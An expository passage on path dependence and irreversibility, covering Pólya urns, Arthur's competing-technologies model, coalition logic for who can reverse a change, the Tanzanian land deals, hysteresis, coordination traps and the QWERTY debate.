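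The effect of early draws also depends on how many balls the urn starts with. Gräbner-Radkowitsch and Kapeller (2024) note in *Path Dependence* that an urn that starts with many balls will roughly keep its initial shares. If it starts with 100 of each colour, eight reds in the first ten draws raise the expected share of red to only 51%, compared with 75% if it starts with one of each. Early accidents may therefore influence a new institution far more than they would influence one that already has many established members and habits.

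### Two competing technologies

In 1989, the economist W. Brian Arthur published a model in which such accidents decide which of two technologies takes over a market. A first version appeared in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). Adopters arrive one at a time, and each is equally likely to be type R or type S. R types naturally prefer technology A and S types prefer technology B, but both technologies become more attractive as more people adopt them. Adopters choose whichever technology is better for them when they arrive, and they keep it.

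The economic historian Douglas Puffert, in an article for the Economic History Association, illustrates the model with numbers. If *a* people have already adopted A and *b* people have adopted B, the payoffs are:

| | Technology A | Technology B |
|---|---|---|
| R types | 10 + 0.1*a* | 8 + 0.1*b* |
| S types | 8 + 0.1*a* | 10 + 0.1*b* |

At first, R types choose A and S types choose B, so A's lead rises or falls by one with equal probability, as in a series of coin tosses. But S types do better with A once 8 + 0.1*a* exceeds 10 + 0.1*b*, which happens when A is more than 20 adoptions ahead. If people stick to their natural favourite in a tie, A is locked in when its lead reaches 21, because everyone then chooses A and the lead can only grow. Likewise, B is locked in if it gets 21 ahead.

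By standard results about coin tossing, A's chance of winning when it is ahead by *x* is (*x* + 21)/42. This is 50% at the start, 74% with a lead of 10 and 98% with a lead of 20. The race takes 441 adoptions on average. An observer who knows everyone's preferences can predict from the beginning that one technology will win, but not which one.

Arthur compares this with markets where returns do not increase. If adoption makes no difference to payoffs, R types always choose A and S types always choose B. One technology may be ahead by about 100 after 10,000 adoptions, but its share is then only about 50.5%. If adoption makes a technology less attractive, for example because its materials become scarce, newcomers choose the other one whenever the lead gets too large. In both cases the shares approach 50% as the market grows, whatever order people arrive in.

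Arthur acknowledges that both technologies may survive if the benefits of further adoption eventually level off. He also assumes that adopters consider only what is available when they choose, and that nobody owns either technology or promotes it at a loss to win the market. Critics who dispute that history left typists stuck with an inferior QWERTY keyboard argue that real suppliers look further ahead.

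### Increasing returns and exclusion

Path dependence is different from increasing returns, where each adoption makes the next more likely. Page shows that neither implies the other, although Arthur's model may suggest that they are the same.

He constructs an urn with one ball each of red, maroon, green and brown. Drawing red adds a maroon ball, and drawing maroon adds a red one. Green and brown work the same way. Drawing any colour makes that colour less likely next time, so there are no increasing returns. But red and maroon together behave like one colour in a Pólya urn, and green and brown like the other, so early draws still affect the long-run shares. Institutions can support each other in a similar way. A strong court may create demand for professional lawyers instead of more courts, and the lawyers may then support the court.

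In another of Page's urns, both colours have increasing returns, but brown's share approaches 100% in practically every run. The urn starts with one maroon ball and two brown ones. Drawing maroon adds one ball of each colour, which raises maroon's share from 33% to 40% on the first draw. Drawing brown adds a batch of brown balls, and the batches are larger in later rounds, so brown gains much more from being drawn than maroon does.

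Page thinks that the petrol car won in this way. Electric cars sold better at first, but most Americans lived in the countryside, and a driver could carry petrol in a can. Arthur is less sure that petrol had to win. He suggests that it gained its decisive edge over steam between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better, and that a fully developed steam engine might have been preferable. Page's argument is stronger against electric cars than against steam cars, which also burned fuel that a driver could carry. Electric cars may therefore have been almost certain to lose, even if petrol beat steam by accident.

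According to Page, path dependence in cases like the keyboard requires that choosing one option makes others less valuable or rules them out. He imagines five people who can buy two kinds of typewriter, each of which becomes more useful as more people own that kind. If buying one kind has no effect on the value of the other, everyone eventually buys both, whatever order the salesman visits them in. The order changes the outcome only if each purchase makes the rival machine less appealing. This effect on rival options isn't enough to guarantee path dependence, but an assessor should look for it first. It is common in politics because a country can have only one constitution at a time, even though it can have hundreds of charities.

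### From railways to governments

In his early articles on path dependence, David listed three conditions that together can make an outcome persist. Puffert illustrates them with the standard railway gauge, which sets the rails 4 feet 8½ inches apart and is used on more than half of the world's routes. George Stephenson, who built some of the first modern railways, took this gauge from the horse-drawn coal tramways he had worked on. Most engineers since then have favoured a wider gauge.

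- **Technical interrelatedness.** The parts of the system have to fit each other. Track and wheels wear out at different times, so a railway that replaces one has to match the other.
- **Increasing returns to scale.** A common technique is more useful when more people use it. Trains can run onto a neighbouring railway's track only if it has the same gauge.
- **Quasi-irreversible investment.** People have spent money or effort that they could not easily recover after a switch, such as the cost of locomotives or the time spent learning a skill.

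Durable equipment alone would have preserved the gauge only until the equipment wore out, and none of the original track or rolling stock is still in use. The three properties together prevent gradual change, because a railway that converts one line at a time cuts each converted line off from the rest. A legal system may have the same properties. Its courts, police and contracts have to follow compatible rules, each rule is more useful if neighbouring regions share it, and lawyers have spent years learning the rules.

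Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, argues that politics is even more prone to such processes than the economy. He defines path dependence narrowly, as a process in which each step in one direction makes further steps in that direction more likely, and identifies four features of politics that encourage it:

- Political action is usually collective. Few people will work for a new party unless they expect many others to join, so they tend to support the parties that already exist.
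- Institutions are everywhere and bind even those who dislike them. People build careers and skills around the rules they have to live with.
- People with authority can use it to change the rules and gain more authority.
- Politics is complex and its results are hard to measure. People tend to accept evidence that fits their existing beliefs, so mistakes can last.

Pierson also expects political paths to be harder to leave than economic ones. A badly run firm loses customers to competitors, but an inefficient political institution seldom has a rival ready to replace it. Politicians would face the disadvantages of switching to a better system straight away, while much of the benefit would come after they had left office. Many institutions also have rules that favour the status quo. But governments can sometimes change course more easily than markets, because they can order everybody to switch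 at once. His example is Britain's move to the metric system, where the main problem was coordination and the cost of switching was fairly low.

These are good reasons to look for path dependence in politics, but they do not prove that it exists in a particular case. If power always helped its holders gain more power, many different constitutions might all end in autocracy. Self-reinforcement would then make the starting point irrelevant, as with the brown balls.

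### Where the test goes wrong

Persistence does not prove path dependence, though it is commonly mistaken for proof. In *Testing for path dependence in economic history publications*, Fourie followed the citations of 1,262 articles in four journals. Articles with twice as many citations after two years had about 72% more after five to eight years. Early attention may attract more attention, but better articles would also attract more citations throughout. Information about the authors and articles explained only about a fifth of the variation in early citations, and the unexplained part predicted later citations almost as well as the explained part. Readers may still recognise qualities that the data do not include, so Fourie does not rule out article quality as the explanation.

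The Pólya urn shows how difficult it can be to tell whether early events help cause an outcome or only reveal it. Suppose someone makes a bent coin and picks its chance of landing heads at random from all values between 0 and 1. Any particular sequence of tosses then has the same probability as the matching sequence of draws from the urn. Three heads followed by a tail, for example, has a probability of 1/20. Early draws from the urn help cause the later majority, while early tosses of the coin only reveal a bias that was always there. Nobody could tell them apart by watching the results, however long they watched. An experimenter could, because adding a red ball to the urn would change later draws, but turning the coin over on the table would not change later tosses.

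Researchers can seldom run such experiments on history, but they can sometimes use accidents instead. Fourie found that articles nearer the front of a journal issue received more citations both early and late. An article's position was only weakly related to its content, so this is better evidence than the 72% figure that visibility has lasting effects.

Statistical tests can help where long records exist. Building on Page's definition of path dependence, Jackson and Kollman's *A Formulation of Path Dependence with an Empirical Example* examines the autoregressive parameter, which measures how much of one period's value carries over into the next. If the parameter stays at 0.9, only about 0.5% of a shock remains after 50 periods, but if it stays at 1, the whole shock remains. They argue that in common models a process can be path dependent only if this parameter varies over time and reaches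 1 at some point. Otherwise the final outcome depends only on current outside conditions. A short record may not show whether the parameter reaches 1, because even at 0.99 about 60% of a shock remains after 50 periods, though almost none remains after 1,000.

Another mistake is to study only the cases that lasted. If 1,000 constitutions each had a 2% chance of collapsing every year, for reasons unrelated to their design, about 133 would still exist after a century. A historian who studied only those 133 could probably find a shrewd founding decision behind each one, even though they survived by luck. The historian would also have to check whether the 867 that collapsed had made the same decisions.

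Theda Skocpol's study of American voluntary associations, which Pierson cites, partly avoids this problem. Skocpol identified 58 associations that had at some time enrolled more than 1% of the population (or half that for single-sex groups), including those that later declined. Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above the threshold for at least five decades and ten are still above it. Pierson regards this as strong evidence of self-reinforcement. But the sample leaves out associations that never became large, which are needed to tell whether an early advantage made the difference. The survivors may also have met a need that any successful rival would have met just as well.

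Evidence of discarded alternatives is useful for the same reason. Arthur mentions a 1433 clock in Florence cathedral whose hands turned anticlockwise, a convention that died out after about 1550. The clock shows that another convention was once possible, but not how close it came to becoming the standard.

The assessor should also consider convergence, where many starting points lead to the same end. The best evidence against convergence is a set of similar places that had different early histories and still differ. Some countries drive on the left and others on the right, although either side would work equally well in all of them. But almost every country has settled on one side, because mixed traffic is dangerous. Having everyone in a country drive on the same side is therefore a convergent feature, while which side they use is path-dependent. Similarly, in Arthur's model there is certain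 to be a single winner, but it is not certain which one. Two people who disagree about whether an outcome was inevitable may be describing the feature at different levels of detail.

Such comparisons are less informative if the places copied each other, because fifty countries with the same law may all have taken it from one original. A world government may have nothing to be compared with. An assessor of the world constitution would then have to examine how close the early votes were, whether the losing drafts would have put different people in power, and whether those people could have kept their rivals out. If the drafts differed only in wording that later judges would have interpreted the same way, the early votes probably made little difference.

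## Listing who could change the feature

An assessor who has traced an outcome to early events still has to list who could change it now. Even if a close early vote decided what the world constitution says, for example, the drafters' grandchildren may be able to rewrite it. Who belongs on the list depends on what "could" means, since the list is empty if undoing a change means turning back time and includes everyone if people may use unlimited time, energy and resources.

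### Reversible for whom

Pols and Romijn avoid both extremes by treating reversibility as a relation between a change and some party. On this view, called relational reversibility, a change is irreversible for a party if three conditions hold:

- The effects will probably last for the party's lifetime or longer.
- The party lacks the capacities and resources to undo the effects, and cannot acquire them.
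- The change destroys something that the party has reason to consider irreplaceable, or creates something that it has reason to think has no equivalent.

The party that could change a feature can be anyone from a single person to the whole of humanity. A change is universally irreversible if all of humanity could not meaningfully undo it, as when the last speaker of a language dies. It is locally irreversible if some group cannot undo it but others could. One of the paper's examples is an anti-gay law, which the people it harms cannot repeal but a later government might. The paper argues that policymakers should still treat such a law as permanent unless it has an expiry date.

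Reversibility is therefore a matter of degree, with tipping points along the scale. Past one, individuals can no longer undo the damage and their community has to step in. Past another, the community doesn't have the time or money either, though a national government or an international organisation might still supply them. A change can pass a tipping point without getting bigger. For example, a village that loses its savings in a bad harvest may no longer be able to afford a repair it could have paid for a year earlier.

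The lifetime condition is the weakest part of the definition. In 2012 Tanzania shortened its land leases for foreign investors to 33 years. A 33-year lease will probably outlast a 60-year-old farmer but not his 20-year-old daughter. It is also unclear what the lifetime of a village or of humanity would be. An assessor can avoid both problems by stating a period in years.

The third condition depends on what people value. If Paris lost the Eiffel Tower and replaced it with a copy, the copy would satisfy a visitor who wants the view but not one who wants the original. The two visitors care about different features. Builders could restore "Paris has a tower like this", but nobody could restore "the tower that Eiffel built is standing".

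### The Tanzanian land deals

Pols and Romijn apply their definition to two European companies that leased village land in Tanzania for 99 years to grow jatropha, an oilseed shrub, for biofuel. The British company, Sun Biofuels, leased nearly 2,000 hectares in Kisarawe, a poor district near Dar es Salaam. The Dutch company, Bioshape, obtained about 34,500 hectares in Kilwa, a remote coastal area. Both went bankrupt within a few years.

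In Kisarawe, Sun destroyed a swamp that had supplied water in the dry months. Villagers who used to find water within half an hour's walk then had to go up to 10 kilometres. The plantation also included an ancestral graveyard, which the company closed to visitors. In Kilwa, Bioshape cleared forest where people had hunted, made charcoal, and gathered firewood and medicinal plants. It paid $12 per hectare for the whole 99 years, and the district government kept 60%, which left $4.80. The land would pass to the central government when the lease ended, so the villagers were giving it up for good without realising it.

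Some of these losses were much easier to reverse than others:

| Loss | Could the villagers restore it alone? | Who else could help? |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the graves | No | The company, which relaxed its ban after pressure from NGOs and journalists |
| The swamp | No, they cannot afford to hire earth-moving machinery | Perhaps the company or the government |
| Rights to the land | No | Perhaps the legislature, by creating a legal procedure for returning it |
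| The forest | No, it takes too long to regrow and they no longer control the land | Whoever controls the land, but only slowly |

The companies' bankruptcy did not return the land to the villagers. A new foreign investor took over the Kisarawe site and announced plans for a livestock ranch. Tanzanian law has no procedure for transferring such land back, and volunteer lawyers working with a land-rights NGO spent several years in the Dar es Salaam High Court without success. After it emerged that district officials had falsified papers about the villagers' consent, the central government helped arrange compensation in Kisarawe, but it could not undo the transfer. The legislature is on the list only because it could change the law, but international institutions were pressing Tanzania to stay friendly to investors.

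Pols and Romijn concede that grading such harms is partly subjective. Two cases are also too few to show how often failed projects leave lasting damage. But they show that a project's end is poor evidence that its effects have ended, and that Tanzania may be able to reverse damage that the villagers cannot.

### A test for coalitions

The list is easier to check if every entry has to pass the same test. A feature is reversible for a coalition, within a given time and cost, if the coalition has a strategy that ends the feature with at least a stated probability, whatever the others do. "The villagers can get their land back" is too vague to test. The claim becomes specific enough for a lawyer to dispute if it says that the Kilwa villages have a strategy, costing less than $100,000, that gives them at least an 80% chance of recovering the land within five years, even if the district government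 opposes them.

Logicians have studied abilities of this kind in detail. Pauly (2001), in *A Logical Framework for Coalitional Effectivity in Dynamic Procedures*, starts with a version that leaves out time, cost and probability. A coalition C can force the outcome to be in a set X if

∃s ∀t: o(s, t) ∈ X

In this formula, s is a joint strategy for the members of C, t is a combination of strategies for everyone else, and o(s, t) is the outcome when people follow both. The symbol ∃ means "there is some", ∀ means "for every", and ∈ means "is in". The formula therefore means that the members of C have a joint plan that leads to an outcome in X, however the others act. In Pauly's coalition logic, [C]φ means that C can bring about a state in which the statement φ is true. If F is the statement that the feature holds, and ¬F means "not F", then [C]¬F means that C can end the feature in a single step.

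The order of ∃ and ∀ matters. Suppose dissidents can smuggle a banned newspaper along either of two roads, and the police can watch only one. Whichever road the police watch, the other would work. But neither road is safe against both of the police's choices, so the dissidents cannot force a delivery. The police cannot force a failure either, since the dissidents might pick the unwatched road. Pauly gives a small game with the same structure, in which neither player can guarantee a result.

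Specifying the required probability of success makes the test more informative here. If the dissidents choose a road by tossing a coin, they have a 50% chance of success whatever the police do. They pass the test if it requires a 50% chance and fail if it requires 90%.

Alternating-time temporal logic covers strategies that take many steps. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman (2002), in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, developed it for computer systems whose parts interact with an environment they do not control. They write ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ for "C has a strategy such that, whatever the others do", and ◇ for "eventually". So ⟨⟨C⟩⟩◇¬F means that C can ensure that the feature ends someday. *Someday* may be a million years away, so an assessor also needs a time limit. Probabilistic versions of the logic, such as the one in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent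 Systems* (2026), include both a limit and a probability. If each step is a year, the claim about the Kilwa villages becomes

⟨⟨C⟩⟩ P≥0.8 [◇≤5 ¬F]

where P≥0.8 means "with a probability of at least 0.8" and ◇≤5 means "within five steps".

The remaining part of the test is whether those who could change the feature have enough resources to do it. *Model-Checking for Resource-Bounded ATL with Production and Consumption of Resources* (2015) considers whether a coalition has a strategy that stays within its resource budget. Such logics differ in whether they limit only the coalition's resources or its opponents' as well. This makes a big difference in a lawsuit, because a village that could win against a district government with a fixed legal budget might lose to one that can appeal forever.

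"Whatever the others do" is a demanding condition. A general strike might bring down a regime because soldiers who could fire on the strikers refuse to. The strikers alone fail the test, since their success depends on the soldiers' choice. The strikers and soldiers together pass, and listing them as a coalition identifies whose support the strikers need. But an assessor who takes the condition literally will conclude that hardly anyone can change anything, since a nuclear-armed state could destroy almost any parliament before it voted. It is better to state which responses count, for example lawsuits, arrests and shootings, but not nuclear strikes.

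The logics also make assumptions that may not hold in real politics. Hawke notes in *The Logic of Joint Ability in Two-Player Tacit Games* that both appear to assume perfectly reliable communication within the coalition. A million citizens may have a joint plan that would topple a regime but no safe way to agree on it. They still pass the test, so the assessor has to record their coordination problem as a separate obstacle. Coalition logic also assumes that agents are independent, so that one agent's choice doesn't limit what another can do at the same moment. Two militias that rely on the same armoury are not independent in this sense. *A minimal coalition logic* (2024) drops this assumption.

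### Votes and vetoes

The test is simplest to apply when people vote. Suppose that five blocs hold 40%, 25%, 15%, 12% and 8% of the votes in the world government's assembly, and that changing the constitution takes at least two thirds. A minimal winning coalition has enough votes to make the change but would fall short if any member left. There are four:

- 40 + 25 + 15 = 80%
- 40 + 25 + 12 = 77%
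- 40 + 25 + 8 = 73%
- 40 + 15 + 12 = 67%

The largest bloc belongs to all four groups, so it has a veto. The other blocs have only 60% between them, so the constitution is irreversible for a clear majority of the assembly. Smaller blocs can also veto a change together if they hold more than a third of the votes. The smallest such groups are 25% + 15%, 25% + 12% and 15% + 12% + 8%. The 25% and 8% blocs fall just short with 33%, because the others can pass the change with 67%.

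A bloc's share of the votes is only a rough guide to its power. Nine coalitions can win, including those with more members than they need. The 40% bloc is essential to all nine, the 25% bloc to five, the 15% and 12% blocs to three each, and the 8% bloc to one. The 15% and 12% blocs are equally powerful because either could replace the other in any winning coalition that contains only one of them. A small shift in votes can also change which coalitions win. If the 12% bloc lost one percentage point to the 8% bloc, it could no longer pass a change with just the 40% and 15% blocs, because the three together would have only 66%.

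A party can have a vote without having any power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasoning About Power in Games* (2017) describes the Council of the European Economic Community, as the Treaty of Rome set it up in 1958. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A proposal from the Commission needed 12 votes. Luxembourg could never decide the outcome of such a proposal, because the other countries all had an even number of votes and so could never have exactly 11 between them. But any other proposal also needed the support of at least four countries, so Luxembourg's vote could matter, for example if it was the fourth country alongside France, Germany and Italy.

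The examples so far assume that every bloc delivers its votes. Suppose instead that each bloc that promises its support has an independent 95% chance of delivering it. The coalition of 40 + 15 + 12 needs all three blocs, so its chance of success is 0.95³, or about 86%. If the 25% bloc joins, the 40% bloc needs only two of the other three, and the chance rises to 0.95 × (0.95³ + 3 × 0.95² × 0.05), or about 94%. An assessor who requires a 90% chance would list the group of four but not the original three.

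A coalition that can end a feature may be unable to choose what replaces it. In one of Pauly's examples, six people have to pass one of two versions of a law. Members 2, 3 and 4 form a committee that proposes a version by majority vote, and all six then vote on it, with member 1 breaking ties. If they reject it, the committee proposes again. Members 1, 2 and 3 can together pass either version or stall forever. Members 1, 4 and 5 can ensure that some version passes, or that none does, but they cannot choose which version. Members 2, 3 and 4 can keep the version they dislike from ever passing, but they cannot guarantee that the other one will pass. Members 4, 5 and 6 have virtually no power, although they are half the group. Opponents of a constitution might therefore be able to repeal it but get a replacement they like even less.

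Political scientists have a related concept, the veto player, which George Tsebelis defines in *Decision Making in Political Systems* (published online 2009) as an individual or collective actor whose agreement is required for a change to the status quo. In the coalition test, a veto player belongs to every coalition that could make the change, so the 40% bloc is a veto player but the 25% bloc is not. Some veto players get their power from a constitution and others from political bargaining. For example, a textbook chapter called *Veto Players* says that parties joining a governing coalition typically acquire a veto over policy changes.

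An actor with a formal veto is not always a veto player in the strict sense. The American president can veto a bill, but Congress can override the veto with a two-thirds vote in each house. Two thirds of each house is therefore a minimal winning coalition for an ordinary law, even without the president.

In his book *Veto Players*, Tsebelis argues that policy is more stable when there are more veto players or when they are further apart ideologically. The first factor is about who can make a change, and the second is about what they want. Two countries might have the same list of winning coalitions, but policy would be much harder to change in the one whose veto players disagree about everything.

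### Wanting a change and being able to make it

The coalition test doesn't cover preferences, so an assessor also needs a list of those who want the change. Ord's three types of unrecoverable dystopia show how much the two lists can differ: none of the inhabitants want an undesired dystopia, some want an enforced one, and most want a desired one. The EA Forum's *Dystopia* entry gives examples of each type.

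Its undesired dystopia comes from the blogger Scott Alexander. Everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day and join in killing anybody who breaks either rule. All the citizens hate this system and could end it tomorrow if they all stopped, but anyone who stops alone will die. The system is therefore reversible for the whole population but not for any individual, and it would be most useful to find out how many people would have to rebel together to survive.

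George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* depicts an enforced dystopia, and North Korea is arguably a real one on a local scale. The rulers could end such a regime but don't want to, while many of their subjects want to but may be unable to. Pols and Romijn describe a similar mismatch using the philosopher Iris Marion Young's concept of structural injustice. The people who would gain most from changing an unjust system lack the capacity to change it, and those who have the capacity have the strongest incentives to keep it.

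The example of a desired dystopia comes from Bostrom. People gradually hand over their work to digital copies of minds or to AI agents, until no conscious beings are left. The resulting society may be technologically brilliant, and its members may insist that they are conscious and that their lives are worth living. They might be able to create conscious beings again, but they are unwilling because they see no reason to.

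The game-theoretic concept of the core combines the two lists. An outcome is in the core if no coalition could move to another outcome that all its members prefer. The desired dystopia may well be in the core, since its inhabitants like it. An enforced dystopia is in the core if the people who want to end it are too weak to do so. The electric-shock society is not in the core, because the whole population could end it and everyone would be better off. It can still be very durable, because being outside the core doesn't guarantee that the members of a coalition can find each other and agree.

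### Agents who are easily missed

Future generations cannot vote or sign treaties today, but they may inherit the power to do both. Whether they belong on the list depends on the time limit. Almost nobody born after today could repeal the world constitution within ten years, but if the limit is 200 years, most of the people who could repeal it have not been born. Future people may also have less power than their parents. Tanzania's population is growing while its land becomes less productive, so the grandchildren of the villagers who lost their land may be less able to recover from the loss.

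A present coalition cannot simply count later generations as members. If a strategy takes four generations and each has an 80% chance of continuing what the previous one began, the chance that all four will do so is 41%. Unless there is good reason to expect later generations to cooperate, the assessor should count them among "the others", whose actions the coalition doesn't control.

Outsiders are easy to miss because they were not part of the original arrangement. The NGOs and journalists who helped reopen the graveyard in Kisarawe had not signed the lease and had no legal power over the land. Outsiders can also make a change harder, as the international institutions that influenced Tanzania's policies did. A world government has no foreign outsiders, so anyone assessing it has to look for opponents and defectors within it.

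The list also needs dates, because parties gain and lose the ability to change a feature. Sun Biofuels could perhaps have restored the swamp while it still had money and machinery, but it came off the list when it went bankrupt. If the 40% bloc in the assembly loses one percentage point a year to the 25% bloc, it still has 34% and a veto after six years. After seven years it has 33%, and the other four blocs can change the constitution without it. The constitution is then irreversible for those four within five years but may be reversible for them within ten. It would stay irreversible if the largest bloc foresaw its decline and used the first six years to raise the threshold or disqualify its rivals.

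### Humanity as one agent, and individuals one by one

Humanity could abolish any government if it wanted to, but this tells us little, because "humanity" includes the government, its police and everyone who benefits from it. Alur and colleagues make the same point formally. If the coalition *C* includes every player, it has no opponents, and ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ only means that some possible course of events leads to the result. In one of their examples, several processors share a computer's memory. A weak requirement, which they call collaborative possibility, is that the processors can always cooperate so that processor *a* eventually gets access. A stronger one, adversarial possibility, is that *a* can get access whatever the other processors do. A dissident who wants to know what she can achieve needs to consider adversarial possibility.

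Treating humanity as a single agent is still useful for showing that something is impossible. In these models, adding members to a coalition never makes it lose an ability, because the original members' plan works whatever the newcomers do. So if all of humanity cannot bring back a lost language, no smaller group can.

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a feature is irreversible because no individual can end it. None of the five blocs can change the constitution alone, but four different groups of three can. Pauly (2002), in *A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games*, objects to models of action that consider agents in isolation, because what happens often depends on what several of them do at once. His 2001 article identifies the one case where checking individuals is enough. If, for every outcome the whole group can force, some member could force it alone, then a single member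 is a dictator, whose choice settles the outcome whatever the others do.

Since larger coalitions keep the abilities of smaller ones, an assessor doesn't have to examine every possible group. Five blocs can form 31 coalitions, but the four minimal winning ones determine which of the others can win. With 30 agents there are more than a billion coalitions, so it is more practical to ask each likely opponent of the constitution whose help they would need and whose resistance they could survive. For the world constitution, one entry might be that the 40%, 25% and 15% blocs could repeal it within a year by an ordinary vote. Another might be that the army and the police could overthrow it within a week, with a 70% chance of success and far greater losses.

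## Finding what makes the feature hard to change

All five blocs in the world government's assembly might dislike the constitution and have the votes to repeal it, yet leave it in place for centuries. An assessor can find out why by listing the obstacles to repeal and sorting them by what would remove them.

| Obstacle | Example | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Lost material or information | The last speaker of an unrecorded language has died | A surviving copy, or a way to re-create what was lost |
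| Revoking cost | A country has built all its ports to one design | Money, labour and time |
| Failure to coordinate | Every citizen would rebel if enough others did | A safe way to communicate and make believable promises |
| Enforcement by someone who gains from the feature | A ruling party jails anyone who campaigns for repeal | Defeating the enforcers, or paying or persuading them to stop |

Imagining each remedy in turn shows which obstacle matters most. For example, the electric-shock dystopia would end if its citizens made a binding agreement, but no amount of spending would end it, so its main obstacle is coordination.

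### From flexibility to irreversibility

The revoking cost of a change is the money, effort and time needed to undo it. Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, treats this cost as one of three variables that determine how reversible a change is, along with how long the effects last and how easily something else can substitute for what was lost. His scale runs from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with irreversibility as its absolute end.

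A wetland illustrates the whole scale. A farmer who grazes cattle on it can take them off by evening, so the use of the land is flexible. If the farmer digs drainage ditches, the use becomes rigid, because someone would have to fill them in and wait years for the marsh to recover. Building a town on the site makes recovery practically impossible, although a rich enough government could still demolish the houses. If the wetland was the only home of a plant that has now died out, that loss is irreversible.

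Revoking costs also depend on when someone tries to undo the change. Suppose an invasive weed doubles its area every year, and the cost of removing it is proportional to its area. Removal that costs $1,000 this year will cost about $1 million in ten years. Other costs fall over time, such as the cost of converting old files as software improves. An assessor should therefore ask what revoking the change would cost at several dates.

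Verbruggen thinks cost–benefit analysis works well for simple decisions but falters for complex ones, where many of the trade-offs do not involve money. His main example is climate change, which he warns could go from reversible to absolutely irreversible.

### Whether a substitute counts as reversal

Verbruggen defines reversibility as the ability to maintain and restore "the functional performance of a system". But he says that substitutability depends on how much weight people give to function versus strict identity. If only function matters, a new bridge fully replaces one that a flood destroyed, whereas if only identity matters, every loss is irreversible, even that of a broken kitchen tool.

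Pols and Romijn object to relying on function alone. A new pair of snail tongs can replace a broken pair, but a newly planted sacred grove, like a copy of the Eiffel Tower, may not satisfy people who valued the original for itself. The same objection applies to the European Union's No Net Loss initiative, which lets developers destroy an ecosystem if they offset the lost biodiversity elsewhere. Pols and Romijn compare this reasoning to claiming that the birth of one baby makes up for the murder of another.

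This objection is about what people have lost, and it is a good reason to let the affected community set the weights when judging a harm. It matters less when forecasting whether a feature will last. If a country holds contested elections again after 40 years of dictatorship, "voters choose the legislature" is true again, so the dictatorship was reversible. Much of the harm it did is still permanent, because the old parties are gone and many of their members died in prison.

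### Hysteresis

Undoing the cause of a change does not always undo its effect. One reason is hysteresis, which means that a system's present state depends on its past as well as on present conditions.

Shallow lakes are a standard example. In a clear lake, underwater plants hold the mud in place and shelter tiny animals that eat algae. If too much phosphorus gets in from sewage and fertiliser, the algae multiply and block the light, and the plants die. Waves and bottom-feeding fish then stir up the bare mud, which keeps the water too dark for plants to return.

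Suppose a clear lake turns murky when phosphorus rises above 200 micrograms per litre, but clears again only when phosphorus falls below 100. At 150, the lake can be in either state, depending on its history. If a town lets phosphorus reach 210 and then cuts it to 190, it has removed the cause of the damage, but the lake will stay murky.

Between the two thresholds, a single large effort may be enough. If the town reduces phosphorus to 150 and removes most of the bottom-feeding fish, the plants may grow back, and the lake can then stay clear without further help. Above 200, the same effort would improve the lake only temporarily. An assessor who knows only the upper threshold will underestimate what it takes to reverse the change. Knowing only the lower one, they may miss the easier remedy.

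### A trap for 100 users

A failure to coordinate can preserve a feature that nobody wants or enforces. Suppose that 100 people use an old technical standard, and each gets one unit of benefit for every person using it, including themselves. A new standard would give each user 1.5 units per user. Everyone gets 100 units now and would get 150 if they all switched, but anyone who switched alone would get only 1.5.

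If *m* people have moved, users of the old standard get 100 − *m* and users of the new one get 1.5*m*. People who compare these figures, and ignore the small effect of their own move, will switch if

1.5*m* > 100 − *m*, so *m* > 40.

When 40 people have moved, each person in either group gets 60 units. Moving becomes worthwhile only once more than 40 have moved, and after that everyone else will follow. Even a group that organises itself suffers losses during the transition. The combined benefit falls from 10,000 units to 6,000 at the tipping point, and those who have moved are worse off than they were at the start until 67 people in total have moved.

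Suppose that switching also costs each person 20 units, for example in retraining. The condition becomes 1.5*m* − 20 > 100 − *m*, so more than 48 people have to move before switching is the better choice. Each extra unit of switching cost raises this threshold by 0.4. If the cost is 50 units, users would only be as well off as before, even if they all moved together. Above that, a perfect agreement to move would not help, because the obstacle is the revoking cost and not coordination.

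The switching cost also creates hysteresis. If returning to the old standard costs 20 units too, users of the new one go back only when it has fewer than 32 users. Between 32 and 48 users, nobody switches in either direction, so a visitor would need to know the history to work out how many people use each standard.

### David's account of QWERTY

The QWERTY keyboard is the most famous alleged example of such a trap. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces it to Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. His machine jammed when the typist struck certain keys in quick succession, and the typist didn't notice because the paper was hidden from view. Sholes spent six years rearranging the keys to reduce the jamming. The arms maker Remington then took over production and made the last adjustments, which let salesmen impress customers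 by typing "TYPE WRITER" using only the top row.

The layout was far from secure at first. The United States probably had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s, and rival designs soon avoided the jamming problem. Some had an "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. But by the mid-1890s the industry was moving quickly towards QWERTY.

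David attributes the lock-in to touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and which its first teachers adapted to Remington's keyboard. Employers bought machines that typists could already use, and typists learned the layout that employers had. Few firms wanted to pay for retraining, since a retrained typist could take the skill to another employer. Meanwhile, the cost of changing keyboards was falling and the cost of retraining typists was rising, so manufacturers adapted to the typists.

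David argues that the market settled on the "wrong system". August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented a different layout in 1932, and David reports that in US Navy experiments in the 1940s, its greater efficiency repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days of full-time work. He cautions that his story does not establish how much of the economy works this way. Others were less careful, and Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996) criticizes a *Harvard Law Review* article that used the keyboard to argue that pure luck decides who wins and loses.

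### The case against the wrong keyboard

The economists Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, re-examined this evidence and concluded that QWERTY is "about as good a design as any alternative". Lewin (2001), in *The Market Process and the Economics of QWERTY*, a largely sympathetic review of their work, describes what they found:

- **The Navy study.** The 1944 report had several flaws, including the way it truncated the sample of QWERTY typists. Dvorak was the Navy's leading expert on time-and-motion studies and may have helped to run the experiments. He also owned the patent on his keyboard.
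- **Dvorak's own book.** In 1936 he and his co-authors compared typing speeds from four unrelated experiments, whose subjects differed in age and ability. None had a control group.
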